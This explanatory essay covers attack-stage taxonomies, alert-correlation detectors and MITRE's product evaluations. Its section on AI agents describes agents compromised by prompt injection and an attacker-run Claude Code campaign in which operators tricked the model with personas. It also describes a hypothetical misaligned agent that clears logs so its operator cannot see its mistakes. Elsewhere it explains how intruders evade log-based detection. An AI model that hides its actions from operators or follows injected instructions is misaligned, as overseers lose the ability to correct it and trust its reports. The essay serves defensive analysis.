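# Attack-stage taxonomies and the defense of AI agents

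## What are attack-stage taxonomies, and what are they meant to do for defenders?

An attack-stage taxonomy sorts an intruder's actions by the step or goal they serve. Breaking into a company's network and stealing its files takes many actions, often spread over weeks: finding out who works there, sending a malicious email, installing a program that survives a reboot, searching for passwords, and copying data out. Many of these actions look harmless on their own. A taxonomy gives defenders names for the stages, so they can tell how far an intruder has got and where to intervene. The two best-known are the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin set out in 2011, and ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains.

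### The Cyber Kill Chain

The term "kill chain" comes from the U.S. military, whose targeting doctrine divides a strike into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls them a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole strike. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applies the idea to network intrusions, where the defender tries to break the attacker's chain. The paper focuses on espionage groups with the money and patience to return year after year, which antivirus software and patching had not been enough to stop. It divides their intrusions into seven stages in a fixed order and matches each stage with countermeasures.

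| Stage | What the intruder does | One countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings | Analysis of visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target by email, website or USB stick | Filtering of web traffic |
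| Exploitation | Triggers the hidden code, through a software flaw or by fooling the user | Patching |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor to keep access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel from the infected machine to an outside server | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs |

The intruder has to get through all seven stages, so one working countermeasure at any of them defeats the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues therefore concluded that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the common view that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time.

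Breaking a link stops only one attempt, though, and these groups try again. The rest of the argument is that defenders can make trying again more expensive. Intruders reuse their tools and servers because new ones are expensive, and each failed attempt gives the defender details (an internet address, a file, an encryption key) that can be used to block the next. An intruder who wants to be sure of getting in has to change everything at once.

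The paper's evidence is a single case from March 2009. On March 3, five people received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The next day, the same sender sent a second email, with another PDF containing the same backdoor. The third email, on March 23, had a new sender, new recipients, a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup, and an exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had seen before. But it had passed through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same backdoor, and Lockheed's team stopped it.

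The case is reasonable evidence that a new exploit does little for an attacker who reuses everything else. But the defenders chose this success from their own files, and they did not report how many intrusions got past the same method or compare their results with those of a team that worked differently. They caught the third email by matching an address and a file, which a team could have done without dividing the attack into seven stages. Analysts used the stages to decide where to look for more such details after each attempt.

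Blocking one stage stops an attack only if the attacker needs that stage. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may not exploit a software flaw or install a backdoor, so countermeasures at those stages would not detect or stop them.

### ATT&CK

MITRE started its catalog of attacker behavior to measure the results of an experiment. In 2010 it set up a research program called FMX on a live part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known espionage groups and another tried to spot them in the computers' recorded data. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the program's main measure of success was how well it detected documented attacker behavior, so it needed a list of that behavior. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows networks. MITRE published the catalog in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

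In ATT&CK, a tactic is the intruder's short-term goal, the reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, such as copying passwords out of the operating system, and many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. A procedure is exactly how one group carried out a technique on one occasion, including the tool and the command it used.

MITRE draws the entries mostly from public reports of real intrusions, and adds some methods that researchers have demonstrated and attackers seem likely to adopt. This excludes attacks that work only in theory. It also means the catalog depends on what somebody noticed and chose to publish, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. They say ATT&CK covers how external adversaries get into a network and operate inside it.

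ATT&CK charts show the tactics side by side, roughly from reconnaissance to damage, but according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics are unordered and need not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An intruder may explore the network, steal a password, and then explore again from the new account. ATT&CK is therefore not a kill chain in the strict sense, and the argument that breaking one link stops the attack does not apply to it. A defender who blocks one technique still leaves the intruder every other technique that serves the same goal.

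Because tactics are goals, the same act can fall under different tactics. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files, which counts as hiding if the intruder does it to avoid detection, but falls under a tactic called Impact if the aim is to deprive the victim of the data. The analyst has to work out the intent from the context.

The current release, version 20 of October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Smaller catalogs cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. The tactics also change, though more slowly than the techniques. MITRE added Impact in 2019, when ransomware and disk-wiping attacks no longer fitted a scheme built around information theft. In April 2026, according to that month's *Updates* (2026), it split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment.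 MITRE defines the second as covering direct interference with security tools and monitoring.

### One action at three levels

Windows event logs record logins, warnings and errors. Investigators rely on them after a break-in, but an intruder with administrator rights can wipe them. ATT&CK classifies this under the tactic Defense Impairment, the technique Disable or Modify Tools, and the sub-technique Clear Windows Event Logs. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than forty procedure examples. In one, APT28, a hacking group that U.S. prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, ran the commands `wevtutil cl System` and `wevtutil cl Security`, which use Microsoft's own tool for managing logs.

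Before the April split, MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020) listed the same command under the technique of that name, within Defense Evasion. The attack had not changed, but everyone who had labeled anything with the old names had to update those labels. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, from the security company Elastic, explains how customers can find and relabel the rules they wrote themselves.

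The kill chain has no obvious place for log clearing. Splunk, another security vendor, assigns it to the exploitation stage on its *Detection* page for this command. The fit is awkward because Hutchins and colleagues used "exploitation" for the moment when the intruder's code is triggered, and an intruder usually gains the administrator rights needed to wipe a log some time after that.

### How the labels reach a defender's screen

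Most defenders encounter these taxonomies through software. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products record activity on laptops and servers, such as which programs start and with what commands, and raise an alert when something looks suspicious. Virkud, Inam and colleagues report in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that these products still depend largely on detection rules, which are queries that an analyst writes to match a known attacker behavior. The analyst usually adds the ATT&CK label by hand, using judgment, and whoever receives the alert sees the label beside it.

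One of their examples, from the product Carbon Black, is a rule for detecting log clearing. It raises an alert when `wevtutil.exe` runs with a command containing "cl", unless the command also contains either of two strings that the analyst associated with legitimate use. Administrators clear logs too, so the rule needs these exceptions. The rule is also narrow, because an intruder can clear logs through PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, or by deleting the log files directly, and neither method has to involve `wevtutil`. This is presumably why MITRE, in its own library of rules, rates a similar rule as giving only "Low" coverage of the technique.

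For some techniques, an alert rule would do more harm than good. Strom and colleagues give the example of `ipconfig`, a command that displays a computer's network settings. Support staff run it constantly, as do intruders who want to learn about the system they have entered, so the researchers suggest logging its use without alerting analysts.

### Three kinds of harmful agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and uses the result of each action to decide on the next. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places text in the agent's input, such as in a web page, an email or a code comment, that makes the agent follow their instructions.

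Suppose an agent with administrator rights on a company's server runs `wevtutil cl Security`. The recorded event would look much the same in all of the following cases, and the rule above would fire in each.

The agent may be compromised, meaning that it belongs to the company and was doing the company's work until an outsider redirected it, for example by injecting an instruction. ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, already has entries for this. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, an entry that the security company Zenity helped write, an attacker manipulates the text an agent's model works from in order to steer the agent's actions.

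The agent may also be the attacker's tool. MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* describes how, in September 2025, a group that was probably Chinese used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Human operators split the attack into small tasks, and the agents did much of the work, from reconnaissance to data theft. This fits easily into ATT&CK, which treats the agent as a tool, like `wevtutil`. For example, the entry lists a search through database tables for privileged accounts as something the adversary did using Claude Code.

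In the remaining case, a misaligned agent acts against the intent of its developer or operator without any outsider's involvement. For example, it might break something during a task and wipe the log so that the operator doesn't find out.

A compromised agent already has the permissions its victim gave it, while an attacker who runs an agent still has to break in. The two cases can look similar, since the operators in the 2025 campaign also had to trick the model, with crafted prompts and invented personas, before it would cooperate. Against an attacker-run agent, a company needs its ordinary network defenses, perhaps faster ones. If its own agent is compromised, it has to control what the agent reads and what it may do afterwards. If the agent is misaligned, cutting off outsiders doesn't help, and the company has to look for the fault in the model or the task it received. Misaligned agents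 are also the hardest to describe in ATT&CK's terms, because a tactic is an adversary's goal and the only possible adversary is the agent itself.

### Three uses, and what would count as evidence

Defenders use these taxonomies to describe attacks, link alerts and score defenses. Hutchins and colleagues had already considered all three uses in 2011. People who recommend a taxonomy tend to recommend it for all three, although it could work well for one and badly for another.

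Description is the most modest of the three. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK "a common language", which should help one company understand another's reports and help an analyst work out from an alert what an intruder was probably after. Popularity is weak evidence of these benefits, since people can use the same words to mean different things. Better evidence would be that analysts who see the same attack independently choose the same labels, and that teams with labeled alerts reach correct conclusions sooner than teams without them.

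A stronger claim is that stages help defenders link related alerts. A large organization's software raises far more alerts than its staff can read, and most are false. If a suspicious attachment, a new backdoor and an odd outbound connection turn up on one machine in that order, they match the stages of an attack and may belong to one intrusion. (Hutchins and colleagues mostly did a different task, linking separate intrusions over time by their shared details to recognize a returning group.) To test whether stages help link alerts, a researcher would run the same recorded activity through a detector with and without them, and compare the attacks caught, the false alarms and the time to discovery. The attacks should be ones that the designers had not seen. The two versions should differ only in their use of stages, because a detector may owe its success to something else, such as a record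 of which program started which.

Defenders can use a taxonomy to score their own defenses. Hutchins and colleagues drew a grid for three attempts by one group, in December, March and June, and marked the stages at which the defenders had a defense in place. All three attempts failed, so a count of successful attacks would have shown no difference. The grid showed that in March the intruder had got past the defenses that worked in December, and that by June the defenders had several layers again. With ATT&CK, the usual score is technique coverage, the share of listed techniques for which a defender has at least one detection rule. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals said they use ATT&CK to judge how well their products work.

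A score like this is useful if it predicts results. Products with higher scores should catch more of the attacks their makers weren't told about in advance, and organizations that raise their scores should then have fewer or shorter break-ins. Comparisons between organizations have to account for budget, since those that can pay for more rules can usually also pay for better staff.

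## Does linking alerts into attack stages catch more intrusions?

Most alerts from EDR software are false. For *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) collected a week of data from 34 computers that a product team at the security company Symantec used for its normal work. During that week, a red team (staff who imitate attackers) ran simulated attacks on three of the machines. Symantec's EDR product, running 67 rules for ATT&CK techniques, raised 58,096 alerts. Only 1,104 came from the attacks, a precision of 1.9%.

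Better rules would help only up to a point, because many attack techniques, such as running `ipconfig` or deleting files, also have everyday uses. Hassan and colleagues judged that six of the ten techniques used most by 93 known hacking groups can be harmless on their own. One of the six is running PowerShell, which Chrome and Firefox sometimes do in normal use. Switching off the rules for those six would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide some of the methods attackers use most.

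HOLMES and RapSheet, two systems that link alerts into attack stages, both scored simulated attacks well above most ordinary activity. Neither can find an attack whose steps match no rule, so the benefit is mainly that analysts look at the right alerts sooner.

### How HOLMES turns records into a score

HOLMES (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) starts from audit records, the operating system's own log of which files programs read, which other programs they start, and which network connections they open. One computer can produce tens of millions of these records a day.

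HOLMES builds a provenance graph from the records. Its nodes are running programs, files, network connections and users, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the first started the second or passed data to it. Suppose a browser saves a file, the user runs it, and the resulting program reads a list of passwords. The graph connects these events even if weeks pass between them, whereas a system that groups alerts by time would probably not link them.

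HOLMES then searches the graph for 16 suspicious behaviors modeled on ATT&CK. Most of these count only if a prerequisite is met. For example, deleting a log file counts only if the program that deletes it has a causal link to an earlier suspected break-in.

If any link were enough, that condition would exclude little, because on a busy computer almost everything is eventually linked to everything else. In one of the paper's examples, an intruder controls a web server, the server writes to its error log, and someone later displays that log with the command `cat`. The graph links `cat` to the intruder, but the intruder would need a second exploit to control `cat` through the log. HOLMES counts how many programs an attacker would have to compromise separately to control a whole path, and in the tests it ignored paths that needed more than three. It also discards matches that were common in attack-free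 training data, unless the program moves more data than it did in training.

This leaves connected groups of suspicious behaviors. For each group, HOLMES scores seven stages by the most severe behavior it found at each: 1 for none, 2 for low severity, 6 for moderate, 8 for high, and 10 for critical. It raises each score to the power (10 + i)/10, where i is the stage's position, so that later stages count slightly more. It then multiplies the seven results to get the group's threat score.

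One test attack began when a user visited a malicious website with a vulnerable version of Firefox:

| Stage | What the intruder did | Severity | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial compromise | Ran a program dropped through the browser | 10 | 1.1 | 12.6 |
| 2. Foothold | Connected to an outside server and opened a command shell | 6 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| 3. Privilege escalation | Nothing found | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
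| 4. Internal reconnaissance | Ran commands such as `whoami` and `netstat` | 8 | 1.4 | 18.4 |
| 5. Lateral movement | Nothing found | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6. Mission | Sent a secret file to the outside server | 8 | 1.6 | 27.9 |
| 7. Cleanup | Deleted the dropped program | 6 | 1.7 | 21.0 |

The product is 1,163,881 before rounding. Multiplication gives much higher scores to groups that span many stages. A critical break-in with nothing after it scores only 12.6. The formula doesn't check whether the stages happened in order. Only the prerequisites impose any order, and most of them require an earlier break-in.

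### What HOLMES caught

The test data came from an exercise run by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, in which a red team carried out nine attacks on seven machines amid ordinary activity. The highest score for harmless activity was 338 and the lowest for an attack was 608, so any threshold between them separates the two groups perfectly. But Milajerdi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing these scores, so the perfect result doesn't reliably predict how HOLMES would do on new data.

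Their second test was fairer. HOLMES monitored a simulated company network live for two weeks, with all settings fixed in advance, including a threshold of 1,378, and the researchers didn't know what the red team was planning. They observed no missed attacks. HOLMES raised some false alarms when system administrators logged in remotely over SSH, a standard tool for controlling another computer. It classed the addresses they connected from as untrusted, so it treated each login as a possible break-in and added up everything the administrator did next. In another two-week period without attacks, it raised no false alarms.

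The researchers suggest no longer treating programs as suspect just because someone started them through a service that checks passwords, such as SSH. This would remove the false alarms, but it would presumably also help an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

The threshold also determines how early the alarm comes. In the Firefox attack, the scores for the first four stages multiply to about 1,990, so HOLMES at its live setting would have raised the alarm during reconnaissance, before the intruder stole the file. The attack that scored 608 would not have set it off. The intruder in that attack installed a remote-access program, connected it to an outside server, deleted the file and did no further harm. A defender would want to know about such an intruder, but the score is low early in an attack because it grows with the number of stages.

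### How RapSheet uses the order of stages

Hassan and colleagues built RapSheet partly in response to HOLMES. They objected that HOLMES needs complete logs kept forever, which companies can't afford, and that it needs a record of normal behavior, which an attacker could corrupt. They also thought its 16 rules were too few to show how the method would handle a commercial product's alerts. RapSheet works on the alerts from Symantec's product and needs no training on normal behavior.

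RapSheet first follows the provenance graph back from each alert to the earliest alert on the same causal path. It groups that earliest alert with all the alerts that descend from it, then sorts them by time. Each alert's score is twice its severity plus its likelihood of success, up to a maximum of 15. Both are rated from one to five, mostly using a MITRE list of attack patterns. For example, adding a program to the list that Windows starts at login is rated medium (3) for both, so it scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

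RapSheet then looks for the longest series of alerts in the group whose tactics follow the left-to-right order of the ATT&CK chart, and multiplies their scores. The alerts don't have to be consecutive. In a simulation of APT3, a Chinese hacking group, the series was execution, defense evasion, discovery and lateral movement, and the group of alerts scored 1,440. Alerts that don't fit the order don't affect the score, so an intruder can't lower it by scattering irrelevant actions among the real ones.

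ATT&CK's tactics are officially unordered, so *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, describes the stage orders in such systems as design choices. Hassan and colleagues defend their order by arguing that some steps depend on others. For example, an intruder has to find other machines before moving to them. That is a good argument for ordering particular pairs of tactics, but it doesn't justify the whole left-to-right order. The method also depends on correct labels, and products often label the same behavior differently.

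RapSheet sorted the 58,096 alerts into 681 groups, of which five came from attacks. Those five ranked 2nd, 5th, 10th, 15th and 16th. An analyst working down the list would have examined eleven false groups before reaching the last attack. The unsorted alerts included about 50 false ones for every true one.

The group at the top of the list was a false alarm. An employee had compressed sensitive files on several machines and uploaded them to an outside website that the company used to store data. These actions match the stages of a theft, in order, and a real theft would have looked much the same. To tell the difference, an analyst has to know what the employee was allowed to do.

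A single entry in the list can also contain thousands of alerts. The fourth-ranked group, a false one, contained 52,403, more than 90% of all the false alerts. An analyst who opened it would have to work out what all those alerts had in common.

### Do the stages help, or the causal links?

Both systems combine stages with a provenance graph, and the graph could account for most of their performance. Milajerdi and colleagues found that removing either HOLMES's learned noise filter or its limit on distant links made attacks harder to tell apart from harmless activity. They also compared ways of combining the stage scores, and multiplication worked best. But they never removed the stages, so their results can't show how much the stages contribute.

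Hassan and colleagues came closer by ranking the same 681 groups in two ways. One ranking used the longest series of alerts in stage order, and the other multiplied the scores of all the alerts in a group after merging duplicates. They compared the rankings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen false alarm (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Multiplication reached 0.79 and stage order reached 0.99. On average, about 140 of the 676 false groups ranked above each attack with multiplication, and about 7 with stage order.

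Since the causal grouping was the same both times, the improvement must come from the scoring. This is the best evidence here that stages help to link alerts, but it has several weaknesses:

- There were only five attack groups, and three of them came from slightly different runs of the same simulation.
- The red team drew the techniques for its two imitations of real groups from MITRE's own lists, so the attacks may fit the ATT&CK chart better than an unfamiliar attack would.
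- Plain multiplication gives huge scores to groups that merely contain many alerts, while the stage method counts each tactic at most once. Some of the gain may come from avoiding this inflation. A version that counted each tactic once but ignored the order would have shown how much the order matters, and the researchers didn't report one for these groups.

Other work suggests that causal links alone are not enough. *DefendCLI* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes running a detector based on provenance graphs on logs from Microsoft's Cyber Defense Operations Center and passing the results to security analysts. Only 0.07% of the alerts were specific enough to act on. Many of the rest lacked details that an analyst could check, such as the command a program had run, though not all of them were false.

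The links are also hard to establish from the logs that companies keep. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026), in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, explain that EDR products save space by recording that a program opened a file, but not when it read from it, wrote to it or closed it. Anyone tracing an attack has to assume that data could have flowed for as long as the program was running. Windows makes this worse, because its background services exchange messages with nearly every program. In the researchers' tests, one such service had links to more than 1,900 others. A simulated attack produced a graph of 33 nodes on a Linux server and 3,173 on a Windows server. The researchers shrank the Windows graphs by 91 to 98% by filtering out services that pass no information between programs and merging similar files. They know of no system except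 RapSheet that has been effective on commercial EDR logs, and even Hassan and colleagues, who built it, had to add a separate log of Windows messages to keep their graphs connected.

Some newer systems link suspicious events without assigning them to attack stages. NodLink, for example, looks for a small tree that connects these events in a provenance graph. Comparing such a system with RapSheet on attacks that neither team had seen would answer the question better than either paper does.

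### Attacks that come in pieces

HOLMES and RapSheet both multiply scores within one connected group, so an attacker can lower the combined score by splitting the attack into unconnected groups. Liu, Shoaib and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Accurate and Scalable Detection and Investigation of Cyber Persistence Threats*. A careful intruder breaks in, arranges a way to return, and disconnects. Later, perhaps after the computer restarts, the intruder reconnects, completes one more step and leaves. If the graph doesn't link the visits, each one looks like a small incident with few stages.

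The Firefox attack shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the intruder had spread it over four unconnected visits, one for the break-in and foothold and one each for reconnaissance, theft and cleanup. The visits would score about 108, 18, 28 and 21, while the attack as a whole scored 1.16 million. Reconnecting might match one or two low-severity rules and multiply the later scores by about five, but every visit would still score below the 338 that harmless activity reached.

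Liu and colleagues didn't demonstrate this failure on either system, but argue that it follows from the design. They say they could not compare directly because the earlier evaluations used private data or data without attacks of this kind. Milajerdi and colleagues had already acknowledged a similar problem, where an attacker enters through several points and leaves separate graphs. It is uncertain how often this would work for an attacker in practice, since a returning intruder may reuse a file from an earlier visit, and the graph could connect the two visits through that file.

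Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called CPD. Its first rules record every action that could prepare for an attacker's return, such as a new entry in the list of programs that start at login. CPD then checks whether each program with a remote connection started through one of those mechanisms. If it did, CPD adds the missing link by drawing an artificial edge between the preparation and the return, even across a restart. Finally, it ranks the linked pairs by signs of an attack, including nearby techniques from other stages, such as password theft.

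The researchers tested CPD on five datasets containing 12 such attacks, and it detected all of them. The first rules alone produced between 3,256 and 63,460 false alarms per dataset. Requiring a causal link to a later remote connection removed at least 98% of these, leaving between 35 and 117, and the final ranking, which uses attack stages, reduced them to between 4 and 23. These final counts are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the cutoff at the score of the lowest-ranked real attack, which a company wouldn't know. CPD also covers only about a third of the methods that ATT&CK lists for keeping access, though these include the ten most common.

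Many newer detectors process records in short time windows, which can split up an attack even when the attacker doesn't. Heinzl and Nissl point out that one of these detectors, CrossGuard, uses 15-minute windows, although the steps of the attacks in its own industrial test were 45 to 75 minutes apart. CrossGuard relies on other software to connect the steps.

Several systems from 2026 try to carry information across these gaps or fill them from other sources. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), a language model assigns suspicious fragments to eight stages. It carries a running summary of the case, including the stages confirmed so far, from one window to the next, so evidence of a slow attack can accumulate. But only fragments the system has confirmed as highly suspicious enter the summary, so an attacker whose individual steps all look mild may never appear in it. StageFinder,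 the system in *Learning the APT Kill Chain* (2026), adds alerts from network monitoring to the provenance graph. If a network sensor flags a download, the graph connects that alert to the program responsible, which gives StageFinder more evidence for estimating the current stage.

*DeepChronos* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that most systems decide which events are suspicious before linking them. If the detector dismisses an event, the system can't recover it when it turns out to fit an attack. DeepChronos instead uses the expected progression of an attack during detection. Of the systems discussed here, it is the most direct attempt to use stages to catch intrusions that would otherwise go unnoticed. It analyzes records of network traffic, so it needs no software on each computer and can handle encrypted connections, but it has less information about cause and effect inside a machine.

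Requiring alerts to follow a strict order of stages can also hide attacks. According to Heinzl and Nissl, a system called KnowHow discards series of techniques that violate its order of tactics and stages. RapSheet ignores only the alerts that don't fit and still scores the others. If an intruder returned to an earlier stage, the attack's score in RapSheet would drop only a little, but a stricter system might miss the attack.

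All of these methods depend on records that an intruder may be able to delete. Heinzl and Nissl examined 38 papers on detectors that use provenance graphs or similar data from computers, and found that 28 either trust the records or leave tampering out of scope. None of the 38 papers identifies which of its conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged. HOLMES tolerated an accidental gap in one of the nine DARPA attacks, which still scored 55,342 even though the log lacked events from the intruder's outside connection and cleanup. An intruder who deliberately cleared logs could do more damage by removing the records that connect one stage to the next.

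## Have products and organizations become better at defense since adopting these frameworks?

Commercial security products do better on tests built around ATT&CK than they did in 2018, and organizations discover intrusions much sooner than they did in 2011. It is much harder to show that attack-stage taxonomies caused either change, because many other things changed in those years and nobody appears to have compared organizations that use a taxonomy with similar ones that don't.

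### MITRE's early exercises

The earliest evidence comes from FMX, the MITRE research program that gave rise to ATT&CK. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program tested detection rules on about 250 computers that MITRE employees used for their daily work. The program held six exercises in 2012 and 2013. In each, a blue team tried to reconstruct what a red team had done on the network. A white team planned the exercise and compared the two teams' accounts afterwards.

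The red team started with a remote-access program already running on one machine, because the researchers wanted to test detection after a break-in. The blue team began its search several weeks after the attack, knowing only that it had happened within a period of about a month. After each exercise, the researchers revised the rules that had missed something or raised too many false alarms.

One of these rules flagged built-in Windows commands that intruders often use, such as the one for scheduling a task. It raised too many false alarms, so after the first exercise the researchers changed it to flag only several such commands run close together. In the second exercise, the red team renamed the programs and the rule stopped working. The blue team then searched for the options that usually follow these commands, since renaming a program doesn't change its options. This search raised more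 false alarms but found the red team.

Strom and colleagues report the results of the first three exercises only in words, without detection rates or counts of false alarms. The blue team found much of the red team's activity in the first exercise and had its worst result of the series in the second. In the third, it found most of the activity but struggled to work out which data the red team had taken and how the red team had kept its access.

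The exercises also had no comparison group. A second blue team with the same records but without ATT&CK would have shown what ATT&CK added. Between exercises, MITRE installed more sensors, the blue team gained experience, and the red team adapted its methods. From the third exercise on, the red team deliberately took some actions that the existing rules should catch. Strom and colleagues credit the blue team's success in the first exercise largely to sensors that recorded the full command whenever a program started, which a team could install without any taxonomy.

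MITRE began developing ATT&CK in 2013, so the catalog can't have guided any exercise held in 2012. The exercises are good evidence that rules improve when they are tested against repeated attacks on a working network. But the exercises helped produce ATT&CK, so they can't serve as an independent test of it.

### How the ATT&CK Evaluations work

Since 2018, MITRE has tested commercial products in a series of rounds called the ATT&CK Evaluations. For each round, it picks one or more real hacking groups and builds a network on which vendors install their products. MITRE then imitates the groups' attacks step by step. Lex Crumpton, the program's technical lead, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors don't know which techniques MITRE will choose, although a document describes the techniques in scope. This document leaves vendors better prepared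 than they would be for a real attack.

In the detection tests, the attack runs to the end and the products may not block it. MITRE grades what each product showed at every substep. Suppose the intruder clears a Windows event log, as in the earlier example. The possible grades are:

- **None:** the product has no record of the command.
- **Telemetry:** it recorded the command but did not treat it as malicious.
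- **General:** it raised an alarm without explaining what the command was for.
- **Tactic:** the alarm also gave the intruder's purpose, such as interfering with security monitoring.
- **Technique:** the alarm gave both the purpose and the method.

MITRE also records whether an alarm came late or only after the vendor changed the product's settings. The later rounds add protection tests, in which products may block the attack and MITRE records the step at which they block it.

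MITRE publishes the grades but does not rank the products, so vendors can summarize the results in their own favor. After the 2020 round, the security company CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that the 20 steps consisted of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 substeps and raised an alarm for 64, or 37% of all 174. The company presumably counted a step as detected if its product had caught any part of it.

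### What improved between 2018 and 2022

Shen and colleagues analyzed the first four rounds. In total, 37 vendors took part, with participation rising from 12 in 2018 to 30 in 2022. Most products recorded more of the attack in 2022 than in 2020, and the weakest improved a lot. AhnLab's product, for example, recorded 52% of substeps in 2020 and 76% in 2022. By 2022, three quarters of the products recorded more than 80% of the attack.

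The products also became more likely to raise an alarm about what they recorded. For the average technique, the share of recorded substeps that led to an alarm rose from 69.8% in 2020 to 85.5% in 2022. The actions least likely to lead to an alarm were mostly ones that resemble normal work. In 2020, the products recorded the collection of emails 95% of the time, but only 38% of those records led to an alarm.

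The alarms became more detailed too. Shen and colleagues gave each recorded substep one point for telemetry, two for a general alarm, three for a tactic and four for a technique, and divided the total by the maximum possible. The median score for a technique rose from 50% in 2019 to 72% in 2020 and 88% in 2022. However, a vendor can raise this score without detecting anything new by adding an ATT&CK label to an alarm its product already raised, though the label may help an analyst.

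Comparing rounds of MITRE's evaluations is difficult because MITRE imitates different groups each time and has changed its grades and definitions. In 2020, every product recorded the technique Archive Collected Data, in which an intruder compresses or encrypts files before stealing them. In 2022, only one of the 30 products did. The products had probably not lost the ability to detect it. Shen and colleagues explain that intruders can carry out the same technique in very different ways, and that products need different abilities to detect them. An improvement between rounds could likewise mean that the second attack was easier to detect.

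Even a real improvement could have causes other than ATT&CK. The number of data sources listed in the results, such as files, network traffic and logins, rose from 9 in 2019 to 41 in 2022. Part of that increase reflects finer categories, but products also drew on new kinds of records, which make more activity visible whether or not anyone sorts attacks into tactics. The Evaluations may also have helped, since a poor public result gives a vendor a reason to fix its product. That benefit would come from using ATT&CK as a common list for testing, whether or not attack stages help to detect anything.

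### Recording an attack and stopping it

Shen and colleagues also checked whether commercial products record enough to connect the steps of an attack, as HOLMES and RapSheet do. They drew a graph of the causal links between the steps of the 2022 attack. For each product, they removed the steps it hadn't recorded and looked at whether the graph split into more pieces. The attack involved six computers, so a complete record should leave six connected pieces, or five for a product that doesn't run on Linux.

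The graph stayed in one piece for 25 of the 30 products. It broke into 10 pieces for Cisco's product, 11 for Cylance's and 13 for Rapid7's. The researchers drew the connections themselves, using their knowledge of the attack. The result therefore shows that most products recorded the steps needed to connect an attack on each machine, but not that the products connected those steps during the attack.

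Blocking was much less consistent. Of the 30 vendors, 22 took part in the nine protection tests:

| Protection test | Products that blocked the attack | Blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 2 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 16 of 22 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 15 of 22 | 68.2% |
| 6 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 7 (Linux) | 9 of 17 | 52.9% |
| 8 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 9 | 18 of 22 | 81.8% |

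MITRE created tests 3 to 6 by splitting one continuous attack on a single machine into four parts. Shen and colleagues argue that blocking rates dropped in tests 3, 4 and 5 because the products no longer had the earlier steps as context. Test 4, for instance, had only two steps, in which the intruder copied the contents of the disk and of the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and an administrator might do the same.

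The explanation is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it. Shen and colleagues say that tests 3, 4 and 5 used stealthier methods than the others, which would also lower the rates. Test 6 was cut from the same attack, yet 20 of 22 products blocked it. MITRE ran the uncut attack only as a detection test, so there is no blocking rate for comparison. To find out how much context matters, MITRE would have to run the same steps with and without the earlier part of the attack, with blocking switched on both times.

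The blocking rate also doesn't measure how far the intruder got before being blocked. In each of two tests, 21 of 22 products blocked the attack, but many did so later in the second test. In the first, a Word document downloaded and ran a malicious program, and 19 products had stopped the attack by that point. In the second, the intruder logged in with a stolen password before downloading a program. Only about half of the products stepped in when that program ran and contacted an outside server, and most of the others did so only once it was gathering information about the system.

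Shen and colleagues suggest that many products, like HOLMES, wait for several suspicious actions before they respond. They also found no sign that products learned from one machine to the next. The intruder used the same tools on different computers in tests 2 and 3, and the products did worse in test 3.

### False alarms and missing vendors

A product could get a perfect detection grade by raising an alarm about everything. The results that Shen and colleagues analyzed don't include counts of false alarms, so they can't show whether products raised more true alarms in 2022 because they became more accurate or more sensitive. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warns that a product that raises an alarm for every technique may flood its users with false alarms. The analyst also argues that any product should at least be able to catch an imitation of a well-known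 group.

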